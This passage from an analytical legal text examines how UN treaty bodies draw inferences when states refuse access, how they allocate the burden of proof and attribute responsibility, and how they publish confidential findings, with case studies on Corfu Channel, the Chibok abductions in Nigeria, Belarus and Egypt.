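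This criticism is probably weaker against decisions on individual complaints, at least for the two best-known organisations, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The chapter on patterns in Casalin, Dembour and Klocker's book counts 77 treaty-body decisions in 2022. Only thirteen mentioned either organisation, and a committee used their work directly in its findings in only six. Citations may understate the organisations' influence, though, because committee members and staff read such reports whether or not they cite them.

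### Inferring facts from a party's control and silence

An adverse inference treats a party's refusal to produce evidence it controls as some evidence against that party. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) is the leading case on what a court should do when a state controls the place where the proof would be. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946. Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, had connived with Yugoslavia in laying them, or at least had known about them.

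The court gave the first claim little attention because Britain offered no evidence for it. For the second, Britain relied on Lieutenant-Commander Kovacic, who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers at the port of Sibenik. The court sent two experts there to check. It then held that what Kovacic had seen himself did not prove that those ships had laid mines off Albania, that what he reported from others was not conclusive evidence, and that such a serious charge required more certainty.

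Britain won on the third claim. The court said that a state's control of its waters neither proves that it knew what happened there nor shifts the burden of proof. But because that control often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, the victim should be allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

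Two sets of facts persuaded the court. The first concerned Albania's conduct. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers that May. After the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British navy's presence but not about the mines, and it opened no investigation. The second concerned what lookouts on the coast could have seen. The court's experts calculated that laying the mines would have taken two to two and a half hours, with the ships passing within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, they had a blacked-out motor ship sail past a monastery where Albania said it kept a lookout post, and people on shore clearly saw and heard the ship. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

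Albanian officials attended those tests, so the best-known authority for drawing inferences against a state that controls the evidence depended partly on a site visit. An inquiry that has been refused entry can cite the principle, but it may not have evidence as strong as the night test to apply it to.

The same judgment notes that Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The court declined to draw any conclusion from that refusal beyond what the events supported.

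The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), which concerned a student who disappeared in 1981. The court held that once someone has shown that a government carries out or tolerates a practice of disappearances, circumstantial evidence or logical inference may prove a particular person's disappearance, as the chapter on patterns in Casalin, Dembour and Klocker's book recounts. The court also said that a state's silence or evasive answer may count as an admission unless the record or the law indicates otherwise.

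An inquiry into systematic torture usually reasons from individual cases to the practice. If investigators accept a doubtful account because it fits the pattern, they can't then count that account as proof of the pattern. The Committee against Torture similarly said in *A.Y.* that widespread violations in a country don't by themselves show that a particular person is at risk.

The European Court of Human Rights gave perhaps the clearest example of a limited inference in *Timurtaş v. Turkey* (2000). A father had a photocopy of an official report that recorded his son's detention. The government said that the copy was not genuine and that its reference number belonged to a different document, but it would not hand that document over. The court inferred that the photocopy was authentic. It later adopted Rule 44C, which lets it draw appropriate inferences when a party fails to produce evidence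 the court has asked for.

The conditions for an inference were good in *Timurtaş* because the withheld item was specific, the government admitted having it, and the item would have settled the point if the government had been telling the truth. Belarus's missing email file meets most of these conditions, since a genuine message from 09:25 would have helped clear Belarus. A refusal to admit visitors to a whole country is much vaguer evidence.

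### When inference becomes a reversal of the burden

An investigator who draws an adverse inference weighs the refusal alongside the other evidence, and the allegation can still fail. If the investigator instead reverses the burden of proof, the accused party loses unless it disproves the allegation. The difference is clearest when neither side has much evidence, because a weakly supported allegation fails under an ordinary burden, even against a state that stays silent, but succeeds under a reversed one.

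Some readers thought the International Court of Justice had crossed this line, although it denied doing so. An editorial comment on the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case*, argued that the looser rule on evidence had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". This criticism has some merit, because Albania's failure to protest or investigate counted heavily against it. But if the people on shore had neither seen nor heard the ship on that January night, Albania could well have won without proving anything.

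The Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for civil and political rights, shifts the burden of proof to the state in torture complaints. The chapter on this practice in Casalin, Dembour and Klocker's book describes three steps. The complainant first supports the allegation with some credible evidence, which may be no more than a detailed account. The committee then presumes the alleged facts are true. The state can rebut the presumption, but only with evidence that answers the specific allegation. In a 1997 case, Peru supplied medical reports and information about Red Cross visits to a prisoner, but lost because it had not addressed the torture he described.

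The reason is that the state holds both the prisoner and the records. In *Maya v. Nepal* (2017), Nepal said the army had no record of detaining the complainant. The committee replied that asking a victim of illegal detention for records of it would mean demanding a *probatio diabolica* ("devil's proof"), which nobody could supply. If someone dies in custody, the committee presumes an unlawful killing unless a thorough, prompt and impartial investigation shows otherwise.

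The chapter concludes that allegations of forced confession shift the burden of proof automatically, but one of its cases contradicts this. In *Rakhmatov v. Tajikistan* (2008), five people said officials had tortured them into confessing, and Tajikistan did not respond. The committee accepted four of the claims and rejected the fifth because it lacked details and supporting documents. The chapter also draws on 26 decisions that its author chose because they contained phrases such as "failure to refute allegations". These decisions show how the committee reasons when a state doesn't answer properly, but not how often it declines to shift the burden.

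When someone challenges a removal to another country, the UN Committee against Torture first places the burden on the complainant to present an arguable case. In a 2021 decision, though, it said that the burden is reversed when complainants cannot elaborate on their case, and the state must then investigate the allegations itself.

These reversals of the burden of proof shouldn't apply in a confidential inquiry merely because a state refuses a visit. A state that detains someone has a duty to keep records and account for that person, but article 20 of the torture convention doesn't oblige it to agree to a visit. If refusing a visit reversed the burden, the Committee against Torture would in effect be abolishing the requirement of consent. The committee seems to have respected this distinction in the case of Belarus, where it recorded the refusal in its account of the procedure but did not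 mention it among the reasons for its conclusion.

The chapter on patterns defends a lighter burden of proof by arguing that even a mistaken decision against a state has some merit, because it adds to the pressure to end a wider practice. This is poor advice for an inquiry, because the pressure depends on people believing the findings, and a government that can disprove one will use it to discredit the rest.

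### A hypothetical calculation

The numbers in this example are invented because too few inquiries have been published to provide real ones. The arithmetic still shows why a refusal often proves less than it seems to, and why independence matters so much.

Suppose investigators think, before the refusal, that an allegation has a 30 per cent chance of being true. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. To take account of a piece of evidence, they multiply the odds by how likely that evidence is if the allegation is true, divided by how likely it is if the allegation is false.

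odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

If guilty parties are twice as likely to refuse as innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 2. A refusal then raises the odds to about 0.86, a probability of about 46 per cent. That is a real increase, but the allegation is still more likely false than true.

Now suppose that guilty parties refuse 80 per cent of the time and innocent ones 70 per cent, because innocent governments also dislike foreign inspectors. A guilty party is then only 1.14 times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt from about 30 per cent to about 33 per cent. An investigator who considers only how often guilty parties refuse will treat the refusal as stronger evidence than it is.

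The weight of testimony depends on whether the accounts are independent. Suppose investigators have ten accounts, each 1.5 times as likely if the allegation is true as if it is false. Each account alone is weak evidence. If the accounts are independent, together they raise the odds that the allegation is true by a factor of about 58 (1.5^10). If all ten derive from one source, they raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5, however many reports repeat them.

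| Evidence added to a starting probability of 30 per cent | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, with guilty parties refusing 80% of the time and innocent ones 70% | 1.14 | 33% |
| Ten accounts from one source | 1.5 | 39% |
| Refusal, twice as likely from a guilty party | 2 | 46% |
| Ten accounts that derive from three independent sources | 3.4 | 59% |
| Ten independent accounts | 58 | 96% |

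With these numbers, investigators gain far more by establishing that their witnesses are independent than by arguing about what the refusal means. Refusal to hand over a specific file can be stronger evidence. If almost any innocent party would hand it over because it would clear them, the ratio might be 10, which would raise the probability to 81 per cent.

Real accounts are seldom wholly independent or wholly copied, so the true factor in the calculation usually lies between the extremes. The starting figure is a judgment, and honest investigators could disagree about it. They should also avoid counting the refusal both in the starting figure and as new evidence. A committee can use the method in private to find out which assumption its conclusion depends on, but it would be a mistake to print "96 per cent" in a report.

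### Claims that outside evidence proves well and badly

Outside evidence is strongest for things that many people could observe separately. Former detainees who don't know one another can establish that a practice existed, what methods officers used and which agency the officers belonged to. Published laws and government figures can show what the authorities did about complaints. An outside record can establish when an event happened or contradict an official account.

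An inquiry that is refused access struggles to prove what happened between a few people in a closed room. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice inferred that Albania knew about the mines, but their origin remained "a matter for conjecture". Inquiries into torture face the same difficulty when they try to establish responsibility above the officers who beat prisoners. Without an insider or an internal document, the evidence may be equally consistent with an order from above, a commander's tolerance of the beatings, or habitual practice within the agency.

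Numbers are also hard to establish. Witnesses can prove that killings took place in a city while the total remains uncertain by thousands. An inquiry can't calculate from exiles' accounts what share of all detainees police tortured, because the exiles aren't a random sample. It is even harder to establish that something never happened. Accounts from twenty prisons can't rule out abuse at a twenty-first, and a lack of complaints from that prison may mean that nobody was hurt there or that nobody who was hurt has got out.

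## What responsibility an inquiry can establish, and with what effect

An investigator can be sure that police beat a prisoner and still not know which officer did it, whether other prisoners were beaten too, or whether the government could have stopped it. An investigator may therefore make a finding on any of four questions: whether the harm happened, whether it was systematic, whether the state is responsible, and whether a particular person is guilty of a crime. Treaty bodies deal with the first three and leave guilt to criminal courts.

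A finding that a state is responsible doesn't depend on a finding that an individual is guilty. A court may acquit the only officer on trial for a beating because no witness can identify him, although the beating certainly took place and the state is responsible for it. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, that a state can be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted an individual of it.

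### Why committees leave guilt to criminal courts

Human rights treaties impose duties on states, so a committee has no individual defendant before it. A criminal court must establish who committed an act and with what intent, and let the accused challenge the evidence. In a confidential inquiry, an officer may never learn that a witness has mentioned him. If the committee published his name, it would condemn him without a hearing and might make it harder to try him fairly later.

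Committees can address impunity without deciding whether any suspect is guilty. The torture convention requires states to make torture a crime, to investigate it, and to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory. If prosecutors ignore complaints, the committee can find that the state has breached the convention.

Campbell (2019) points out in *Beyond the Courtroom* that a criminal trial decides whether the accused is guilty, and that its purpose is not to assess police failures or social attitudes. By contrast, when the women's committee investigated the murders and disappearances of Indigenous women in Canada, it examined racist attitudes among police, missing-person policies, housing on reserves and rural transport. All of these may have put women in danger, but a prosecutor could not charge anyone for a lack of rural transport.

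### When a state answers for what people do

Attribution is the legal link that makes a person's conduct count as the state's own. The standard rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these rules, the conduct of every state organ, from a minister to a prison guard, counts as the state's, and so does the conduct of provincial and local authorities.

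What officials do in their official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even when they disobey orders. An officer who beats a detainee during questioning acts for the state even if the ministry has banned beatings, but not if he hits a neighbour in a private quarrel. Egypt's claim that torture consisted of exceptional individual crimes was therefore relevant only to whether torture was systematic, and did not relieve the state of responsibility for those crimes.

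Torture inquiries seldom need to show separately that the acts are attributable to the state, because the convention counts an act as torture only if an official took part in it, instigated it, consented to it or acquiesced in it. Once the committee has found systematic torture, the state's responsibility follows almost automatically.

A state's responsibility for the conduct of armed groups and other private actors is harder to establish. Their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Proof of secret instructions is usually in the state's own files. An investigator who cannot get that proof can still examine what the state failed to do.

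The Inter-American Court of Human Rights explained the principle in *Velásquez Rodríguez*, the Honduran disappearance case. A state may be responsible for a private crime because it did not use due diligence to prevent the crime or respond to it. Due diligence means reasonable effort. A state falls short if it knew or should have known of a risk and did not take measures that were reasonably open to it, but the crime alone does not prove a breach. (These rules apply to states, whereas an AI developer's liability depends mainly on national law.)

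A state that fails to prevent a crime is responsible for that failure, and it may owe the victims less than if it had committed the crime. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice held that the Srebrenica genocide was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had broken its duty to try to prevent it. The court ordered no compensation for that failure because it could not conclude that an attempt by Serbia would have prevented the killings.

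### The abductions in Nigeria

On the night of 14 April 2014, the Islamist armed group Boko Haram abducted 276 girls from a government secondary school in Chibok, in north-eastern Nigeria. On 5 June, three organisations told the women's committee that Nigeria had gravely and systematically violated the women's convention by failing to protect women and girls from such abductions. They did not need to show that the government had any control over Boko Haram.

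Nigeria did not respond to CEDAW's invitation to comment, despite several reminders. The committee decided in 2016 to open an inquiry, asked for a visit in July 2017 and received consent in October 2023. Two members visited Nigeria for two weeks that December. CEDAW's *Informe relativo a la investigación sobre Nigeria con arreglo al artículo 8* (2025), the Spanish edition of the inquiry report, came out more than eleven years after the complaint.

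The protocol let the committee continue without a visit, so it did not have to wait six years for consent. Much of the report concerns laws, prosecutions and mass abductions that the members could have studied from abroad, but the visit gave them direct testimony from survivors and parents. They also saw a camp for displaced people in the capital. The camp's school had been closed since 2017 because it had no teachers. According to school staff quoted by the Panafrican News Agency, the delegation was the first UN body to visit the Chibok school since the abduction.

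The committee relied on article 2(e) of the convention, which requires states to act against discrimination by any person, organisation or enterprise. It treats gender-based violence as discrimination, so the duty extends to abduction, rape and forced marriage by an armed group. If the authorities know or should know of the risk, they must take appropriate steps to prevent the violence. They must also investigate it, punish the perpetrators and provide reparation. The committee regards failure to do so as tacit permission or encouragement.

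On prevention, survivors said that the teachers and guards on duty had left the school that night, so the girls were unsupervised. The committee held Nigeria responsible as the employer of these staff. This is ordinary attribution, since a failure of duty by the staff of a government school counts as the state's failure. The committee also found that Nigeria knew insurgents might attack schools. It could have documented this better, but its report records that more than 1,200 schools in the north-east were destroyed between 2009 and 2015.

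The committee added that most schools in remote areas lacked basic protection such as fences. It judged their protection against the Safe Schools Declaration, a political commitment to protect education during armed conflict. The declaration dates from 2015, after the abduction at Chibok, so it can't show what Nigeria should have done there. It is a fairer test for the abductions of 110 girls from Dapchi in 2018, 121 students from a school in Kaduna State in 2021 and 137 from Kuriga in 2024, when the government could hardly claim that it had no warning.

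The duty to protect continued after the girls had been taken. According to CEDAW, 57 of the Chibok girls escaped that night and 25 escaped later. Boko Haram released 103 in exchange for prisoners, and at least 91 remain captive or missing. In 2017 the committee asked Nigeria to step up its rescue efforts and report back within two years, but Nigeria did not report. Non-governmental organisations told the visiting members that the government had ended negotiations because of Boko Haram's excessive demands, disagreement among state governments and public opposition. Nigeria gave the committee no account of any other attempt to free the girls, and relatives said it had ignored their appeals. These points count more against Nigeria than ending the negotiations does, because a government may have good reasons to reject a ransom or a prisoner exchange.

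The committee found similar failures in the response to kidnappings for ransom by other armed groups, although the complaint had concerned only Boko Haram. Prosecutions were rare compared with the number of abductions. The national human rights commission said it had received complaints from survivors but had no capacity to investigate them. Survivors also lacked trauma counselling, compensation and help to return to school, although the government had arranged training and counselling for the 103 girls whose release it had negotiated.

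Some of the breaches were in Nigeria's own laws. Twelve northern states had not criminalised marital rape. The constitution excludes Islamic and customary marriages from federal jurisdiction, so the federal ban on child marriage doesn't fully apply to them. Legislation is the state's own act, so the committee didn't have to rely on due diligence for these breaches.

The committee found that Nigeria had violated eleven articles of the convention, whereas the complainants had relied on three. It called the violations grave because Nigeria had failed to protect a significant number of women and girls from serious harm, and systematic because Nigeria had knowingly and repeatedly failed to take effective measures. In this inquiry, "systematic" describes the government's failures as well as the pattern of kidnappings. The women's committee also accepts that discriminatory laws can produce systematic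 violations without intent to discriminate, so its test is wider than the torture committee's.

Nigeria's best defence would probably have been that it lacked the means. Officials in Adamawa State told committee members that they struggled to send enough police to every district. The militants at Chibok arrived in military uniforms and pretended to be there to protect the girls, so a fence might not have stopped them. The committee answered that economic reasons can't justify delay in eliminating violence against women, but it did not work out what protection Nigeria could realistically have provided.

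The European Court of Human Rights is more careful on this point. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), it held that the duty to protect people must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. In its 2017 judgment on the Beslan school siege, it found Russia responsible for failing to prevent the attack, partly because officials had fairly specific intelligence about it. The Nigeria report contains no comparable account of what officials knew in the days before Chibok. Its case is more persuasive on the later abductions, the lack of prosecutions and the neglect of survivors.

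### How much legal weight the findings carry

The Guardian Nigeria's *UN report* quotes the English wording of the committee's finding that Nigeria "is responsible", which sounds like a judgment. JURIST's *UN committee finds Nigeria responsible for violating women’s rights over Boko Haram* (2025) described the finding much as a news report would describe a court's decision. Lawyers disagree about how closely such a finding resembles a judgment.

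Those who consider such findings authoritative point out that states created the committee, elected its members and gave it the task of examining violations. The states also promised to carry out the treaty in good faith, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring the body they set up to monitor it. If every government could overrule the committee on its own conduct, the inquiry procedure would have little point. The Human Rights Committee made a similar argument in 2008, when it described its decisions on individual complaints as an "authoritative determination" under its treaty.

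Some courts have at least partly supported this view. In *Diallo* (2010), a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice said it should give "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the treaty it monitors. Spain's Supreme Court went further in 2018, treating the women's committee's decision on an individual complaint as binding and awarding compensation to a woman whose former partner had killed their daughter.

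The opposing view also relies on the treaty texts. Article 20 of the torture convention provides for "comments or suggestions", and article 8 of the women's protocol for "comments and recommendations". Neither uses judicial terms. Committee members don't have to be judges, and a state can't appeal against a finding or see all the evidence behind it. Campbell recounts that some governments objected to creating a "court of judgment" when they negotiated the women's protocol. Governments that accepted an inquiry on these terms can reasonably object if the committee later treats its recommendations as orders. They may also cooperate more readily with a body that offers dialogue.

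Courts also depart from the committees. In *Diallo* itself, the International Court of Justice said it was not obliged to follow the Human Rights Committee. In 2021 the Court rejected the racial discrimination committee's view that the ban on discrimination by "national origin" covers current nationality.

The sceptics have the stronger argument that an inquiry report is not binding. But the treaty obligation is binding, so a state that has tortured prisoners is in breach whether or not it accepts the report. The dispute is about how readily others should believe the committee. The "great weight" in *Diallo* applied to a committee's interpretation of a treaty, on which it was an expert. It doesn't follow that a court should give the same weight to facts found in a closed inquiry, especially if the published summary omits the standard of proof and the number of independent witnesses. Campbell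 seems right that treaty bodies depend on the strength of their reasoning, which gives them a practical reason to publish as much of it as they safely can.

### Findings as evidence in other courts

A court can use an inquiry's non-binding findings as evidence when it issues binding orders. In June 2023, Canada and the Netherlands brought a case against Syria before the International Court of Justice under the torture convention. That November, the court ordered Syria to do everything in its power to prevent torture and to preserve evidence related to the allegations. The judges drew on reports by the UN commission of inquiry on Syria, which had worked mostly from outside the country.

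The Committee against Torture could not have supplied an inquiry report for this case, because Syria had opted out of article 20 when it joined the convention. The order was also provisional, so the court had to decide only whether the rights at issue were plausible and whether there was an urgent risk of irreparable harm, not whether Syria had committed torture.

In January 2020 the court had already relied on reports by a UN fact-finding mission that Myanmar had refused to admit, when it ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, from genocide. That mission was not a treaty body either. Both orders show that the court will use findings made from abroad, but they don't show that it would accept a short summary of a confidential inquiry as proof at a final judgment. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's military activities in Congo, the court said it preferred evidence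 from people with direct knowledge, particularly if judges had cross-examined them.

For national prosecutors, a committee's finding is mostly background. It can help show that torture was widespread, which matters if the charge is a crime against humanity, but it can't identify the defendant. In 2016, when the commission of inquiry on Syria had already been reporting for five years, the UN General Assembly set up a separate body to collect evidence and prepare case files for prosecutors. Governments evidently thought criminal courts needed more than the commission's reports.

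Nigeria's convictions in 2018 and 2023 don't show that the inquiry had an effect, because they came before CEDAW published its findings. In 2018 a special court convicted the first person for taking part in the Chibok abduction and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. In 2023 the Federal High Court convicted Boko Haram members of sexual violence as acts of terrorism, which CEDAW calls a precedent.

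### What the ILO can do

The ILO has a further step that the treaty bodies lack. A government that rejects a commission of inquiry's recommendations can take the complaint to the International Court of Justice, whose decision is final. If a government does not carry out the recommendations in time, article 33 of the ILO Constitution allows the Governing Body to recommend "such action as it may deem wise and expedient" to the organisation's annual conference.

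The ILO's conference first used article 33 against Myanmar in 2000, after a commission reported on forced labour there in 1998. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country to make sure they did not support forced labour. Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a complaints procedure for victims in 2007. Both changes are documented, though Myanmar was also under other international pressure at the time. The conference used article 33 against Belarus in June 2023, almost nineteen years after a commission had reported on trade union rights there. It used the article against Myanmar again in June 2025, following a 2023 commission report.

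Article 33 does not itself impose sanctions, so its effect depends on what members choose to do. Other bodies can act on a commission's findings without waiting for the ILO to use Article 33. The European Union withdrew trade preferences from Belarus in 2007 over trade union violations that the ILO had found, but the International Labour Conference's 2023 resolution suggests that Belarus did not change its conduct.

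### What changed in the countries concerned

The clearest effect of a treaty-body inquiry came in Northern Ireland. In 2018 the women's committee found that the region's restrictions on abortion gravely and systematically violated women's rights. The United Kingdom government disputed parts of the report, including the finding that it had failed to combat gender stereotypes. In July 2019, while Northern Ireland had no functioning government of its own, the UK Parliament passed a law requiring ministers to implement the committee's main recommendations there, and abortion ceased to be a crime that October.

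Parliament turned the committee's non-binding recommendations into a duty under national law. The committee's report was not the only cause, since the change also depended on a campaign in Parliament and an unusual political vacuum. But the statute refers to the report, so the report's influence can be shown without the guesswork that most claims about influence require.

Campbell examined the inquiry into Northern Ireland and four others. The table combines her figures for how long they took with later events.

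| Inquiry | Time to report | What followed | Link to the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, murdered and missing women | 3 years | Reforms, but violence remained high | Hard to separate from domestic pressure |
| Canada, murdered and missing Indigenous women | 4 years | National inquiry, 2016 to 2019 | The committee had recommended one, but a new government had also promised it before its election |
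| Philippines, contraception in Manila | 8 years | Presidential order in 2017 to meet all need for family planning | Consistent with the recommendations, but cause unproven |
| Northern Ireland, abortion | 7 years | Decriminalisation in 2019 | Written into the statute |
| Kyrgyzstan, bride-kidnapping | 5 years | Government said it would make reforms | Too early to judge when Campbell wrote |

The Committee against Torture's two inquiries into Egypt had less encouraging results. The first finding may have helped individual prisoners or discouraged some abuse, but 21 years later the Committee found that torture was still systematic.

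After reporting, a committee can do little to press a government except ask what it has done. Nigeria had already ignored reminders during periodic reporting, so there is little reason to expect much from another letter. Domestic campaigners can do more with a report if a parliament or court is willing to use it. Campbell recommends that organisations decide how they will use the findings before they ask for an inquiry, which is sensible because they may have to wait many years.

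### Two evaluations of the women's procedure

*Bridging the Enforcement Gap* (O'Rourke, 2018) assessed the women's procedure after four inquiry reports. It found that the procedure had largely failed to meet expectations, including the hope that it would correct states' non-compliance with the convention, but still had significant potential. Campbell assessed five reports a year later and was more favourable. She valued organisations' ability to bring a problem to the committee without placing the burden on one victim, and the committee's ability to trace a harm through several institutions.

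O'Rourke and Campbell differ partly because they judged the procedure by different tests. O'Rourke asked whether it had repaired known weaknesses in the convention's enforcement, while Campbell mainly asked whether it could reach problems that courts handle badly. O'Rourke also thought the Canada and Mexico inquiries gave too much attention to civil and political rights. Campbell replied that the Canada report also dealt with education, employment, transport and child welfare, which is convincing for that inquiry. Campbell accepted other shortcomings, such as the committee's near silence on the Catholic Church's role in restricting contraception in the Philippines.

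Neither evaluation can show how often inquiries work, because their samples are small and largely overlap. Campbell acknowledged that the effects were mixed and needed more research. Reports on Mali, South Africa and Nigeria have appeared since, and Northern Ireland's law changed after she wrote.

Both evaluations are also a poor guide to inquiries without access. The women's committee visited the country concerned in all five of Campbell's cases. She wrote that the Committee against Torture had conducted no inquiries, although that committee had by then published its findings on Egypt twice. Her study therefore omitted the best examples of a committee reaching a finding after a state had kept it out.

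## Confidentiality, publication and reprisals

A court, parliament or campaign can use an inquiry's findings only if somebody publishes them. Under the torture convention, the committee may keep the whole inquiry confidential until it ends and then publish nothing. The disability committee also investigates in confidence, but in March 2026 it published its full report on Mexico and the government's reply.

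### What is secret, and from whom

Article 20(5) of the UN Convention against Torture makes all the proceedings of an inquiry confidential. Under rule 78 of the UN Committee against Torture, the documents also stay confidential until the committee decides to make them public. No rule makes them public after a set number of years.

The accused government learns more than anyone else outside the committee, because it receives both the allegations and the findings. The public, the victims and even the organisations that supplied the evidence may learn nothing.

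The table shows what applies in a torture inquiry. The entry on witnesses' names comes from the UN secretariat's 2022 paper on working methods, and the other entries come from the committee's rules.

| What is confidential | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the inquiry | The public, though the state knows | The committee issues a press statement or publishes a summary account |
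| Submissions, replies and other documents | The public | The committee decides to publish; no fixed date |
| Meetings about the inquiry | The public, and any committee member who is a national or employee of the state or has another conflict of interest | No end date |
| Names of witnesses and sources | The public, and the state unless the person consents | No end date |
| Findings | The public, though the state receives them | The committee may publish a summary account after the inquiry ends |

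Witnesses' names are the most important information to keep confidential, but the inquiry rules don't forbid the designated members to give them to the state. The rules only require the members to ask the state not to retaliate against witnesses. Names are protected by the committee's practice and by the limits each witness places on consent. In its summary on Belarus, the committee named the two organisations that had complained, but none of the people who signed their statement or gave testimony.

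The rules require witnesses and interpreters, but not the government, to promise confidentiality. The rules also seem to let an organisation publish its own research, because they cover the committee's documents and proceedings, not the underlying facts.

The committee's one way to speak earlier is through rule 80, which lets it issue statements to the media about its work under article 20 without consulting the state first. For disputes between states, rule 96 requires consultation before any such statement. A government could still object that announcing an ongoing inquiry breaches article 20(5), and the treaty overrides the committee's rules. A statement that gave only the stage of the proceedings would be easier to defend than one that described the evidence.

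Secrecy can also block the regular public review of a state's record. Rule 84 allows the committee to postpone considering the state's periodic report while an inquiry is in progress. Local organisations may then lose their chance to question the government's account in Geneva, and confidentiality prevents anyone from telling them why.

### Consultation without a veto

Once the proceedings are complete, the Committee against Torture may include a summary account of the results in its annual report "after consultations with the State party concerned". Under rule 90, the Committee invites the state to comment on possible publication and may set a deadline. If the Committee decides to publish, it must send the state the text.

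The state can't veto publication. Article 20 requires a state's "agreement" for a visit but only "consultations" before publication, and the two words are unlikely to mean the same thing. The committee doesn't have to publish, though, so a government that cooperates may hope that the result will stay private. Keeping it private is one of the few rewards the committee can offer.

Under its protocol, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities must keep the conduct of an inquiry confidential but is not limited to publishing a summary. Its *Report on the investigation into Mexico* (2026) therefore runs to 51 paragraphs over 21 pages. Because of a UN word limit, the committee put its factual findings in a separate paper on its website, along with an account of the procedure, the source's information and the state's response. It posted the report together with Mexico's observations,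 according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session*.

| | Belarus, Committee against Torture | Mexico, disability committee |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Summary account of 14 paragraphs | Full report, with a separate paper on the facts |
| State's reply | Paraphrased by the committee, which said it would post Belarus's last note online | Posted with the report |
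| From adoption to publication | About 13 months | About 7 months |
| Next step for the state | Report on its response "within a reasonable delay" | Report on progress within two years |

In Mexico's case, six of the seven months were the period that the protocol gives a state to submit observations. The torture convention sets no fixed period, so the time depends on how long the committee takes to consult and when it next issues an annual report.

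The Mexico documents let readers compare the government's own words with the committee's findings. With Belarus, readers have to trust that the committee's summary paraphrases the government fairly, and they can't see the full report to check how it weighed the testimonies. Publication also allowed Mexican campaigners to use the findings. Disability Rights International and a coalition of organisations that want to close such institutions presented them at a public event on 9 April 2026, two weeks after the date on the report.

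### The disputes over Belarus and Egypt

The UN Committee against Torture decided at its session of October and November 2023 to publish its summary of the Belarus inquiry. Belarus told the committee in February and May 2024 that it did not consent to publication. The committee published the summary in its annual report in June 2024 and recorded both refusals there.

Since the treaty does not require consent, Belarus would have had a better argument about timing. Rule 90 puts consultation before the decision to publish, but the annual report mentions no exchange about publication until three months after that decision. An earlier exchange may have occurred, and Belarus had sent its views on the findings in July 2023. The committee also adopted the annual report after receiving both refusals, so it could still have removed the summary. Even so, it should have recorded when it first asked Belarus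 about publication.

Belarus asked the committee to annex its diplomatic note of 8 May 2024 to the annual report. The committee said it would put the note on its website instead, and the report's only annexes list the committee's members and officers. This was a poor choice, though word limits may explain it. Leaving the note out saved a few pages but gave the government a legitimate grievance, because people who read the report on paper or in a library see the accusation without the defence.

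The other objection came from a committee member, Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, who believed that paragraphs 43 to 46 of the annual report conflicted with the confidentiality rule in article 20(5). Those paragraphs contain the committee's definition of systematic torture, its view that other sources supported the allegations, its account of the practice and of impunity, and its conclusion that torture is systematic in Belarus.

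His view is defensible. Article 20(5) protects "all the proceedings" and allows only a summary of their results, so a strict reader might say that the committee may announce its conclusion but not discuss the evidence behind it. On that reading, the sentences about medical evidence and patterns of abuse went too far.

But his objection, as a footnote records it, covers all four paragraphs, including the conclusion. Without them, the committee's summary of results would have included the allegations, the government's denial and a list of recommendations but not what the committee had found, which would make little sense. The first of the four paragraphs only repeats a definition that the committee had published decades earlier, and none of them identifies a witness or reveals anything Belarus had told the committee in confidence. The footnote records no objection to the next paragraph, where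 the committee urges Belarus to end the practice of torture, although any reader could infer the finding from it.

The committee established the practice of publishing over a state's objection in its first Egypt inquiry. Egypt objected to publication in 1996, but the committee published a summary, including its conclusion that the security forces tortured systematically. A state that joins the convention now has little basis for claiming surprise if the committee does the same.

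### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Governments may speak more freely when they are not defending themselves in public. Egypt answered the committee's questions in the 1990s and sent senior officials to Geneva, which it might not have done if the inquiry had been public. But it never agreed to a visit, and Belarus turned one down within weeks. A public inquiry can also fail to win cooperation, as when Myanmar's military rulers ignored the ILO's. These cases are too few, and the governments too different, to show whether confidentiality makes states cooperate.

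The argument from witness safety is stronger, but people often misunderstand it. The government is usually the party most likely to punish a witness, and it is the one outsider to whom the committee sends the allegations. Keeping an inquiry out of the newspapers does little for a witness whose name, village and date of arrest are in the letter to the ministry. Investigators protect that witness by leaving out identifying details. Secrecy towards the public helps against other dangers, such as a hostile neighbour or an armed group, and it lets a victim of sexual violence testify without her family finding out. (An employee who reports on an AI developer would similarly have more to fear from the employer than from the public.)

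Confidentiality also has drawbacks. The public waited almost four years from the first complaint to read the committee's conclusions about torture in Belarus. During that time, foreign parliaments could not cite the finding and lawyers could not put it before a court. People who gave testimony may hear nothing for years, and some will reasonably conclude that nobody read it. Organisations also waste effort, as the Egyptian group did when it learned of the second inquiry late.

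An inquiry could keep most of the protection with fewer drawbacks by concealing people's identities but not the procedure, as the ILO did over Myanmar. The case for concealing an inquiry's existence is even weaker once a state has refused a visit, because the government would learn nothing new from a short public statement and the committee has less cooperation left to lose. Publicity might provoke the authorities to look for the inquiry's sources, which is a reason to consult those sources before making the statement.

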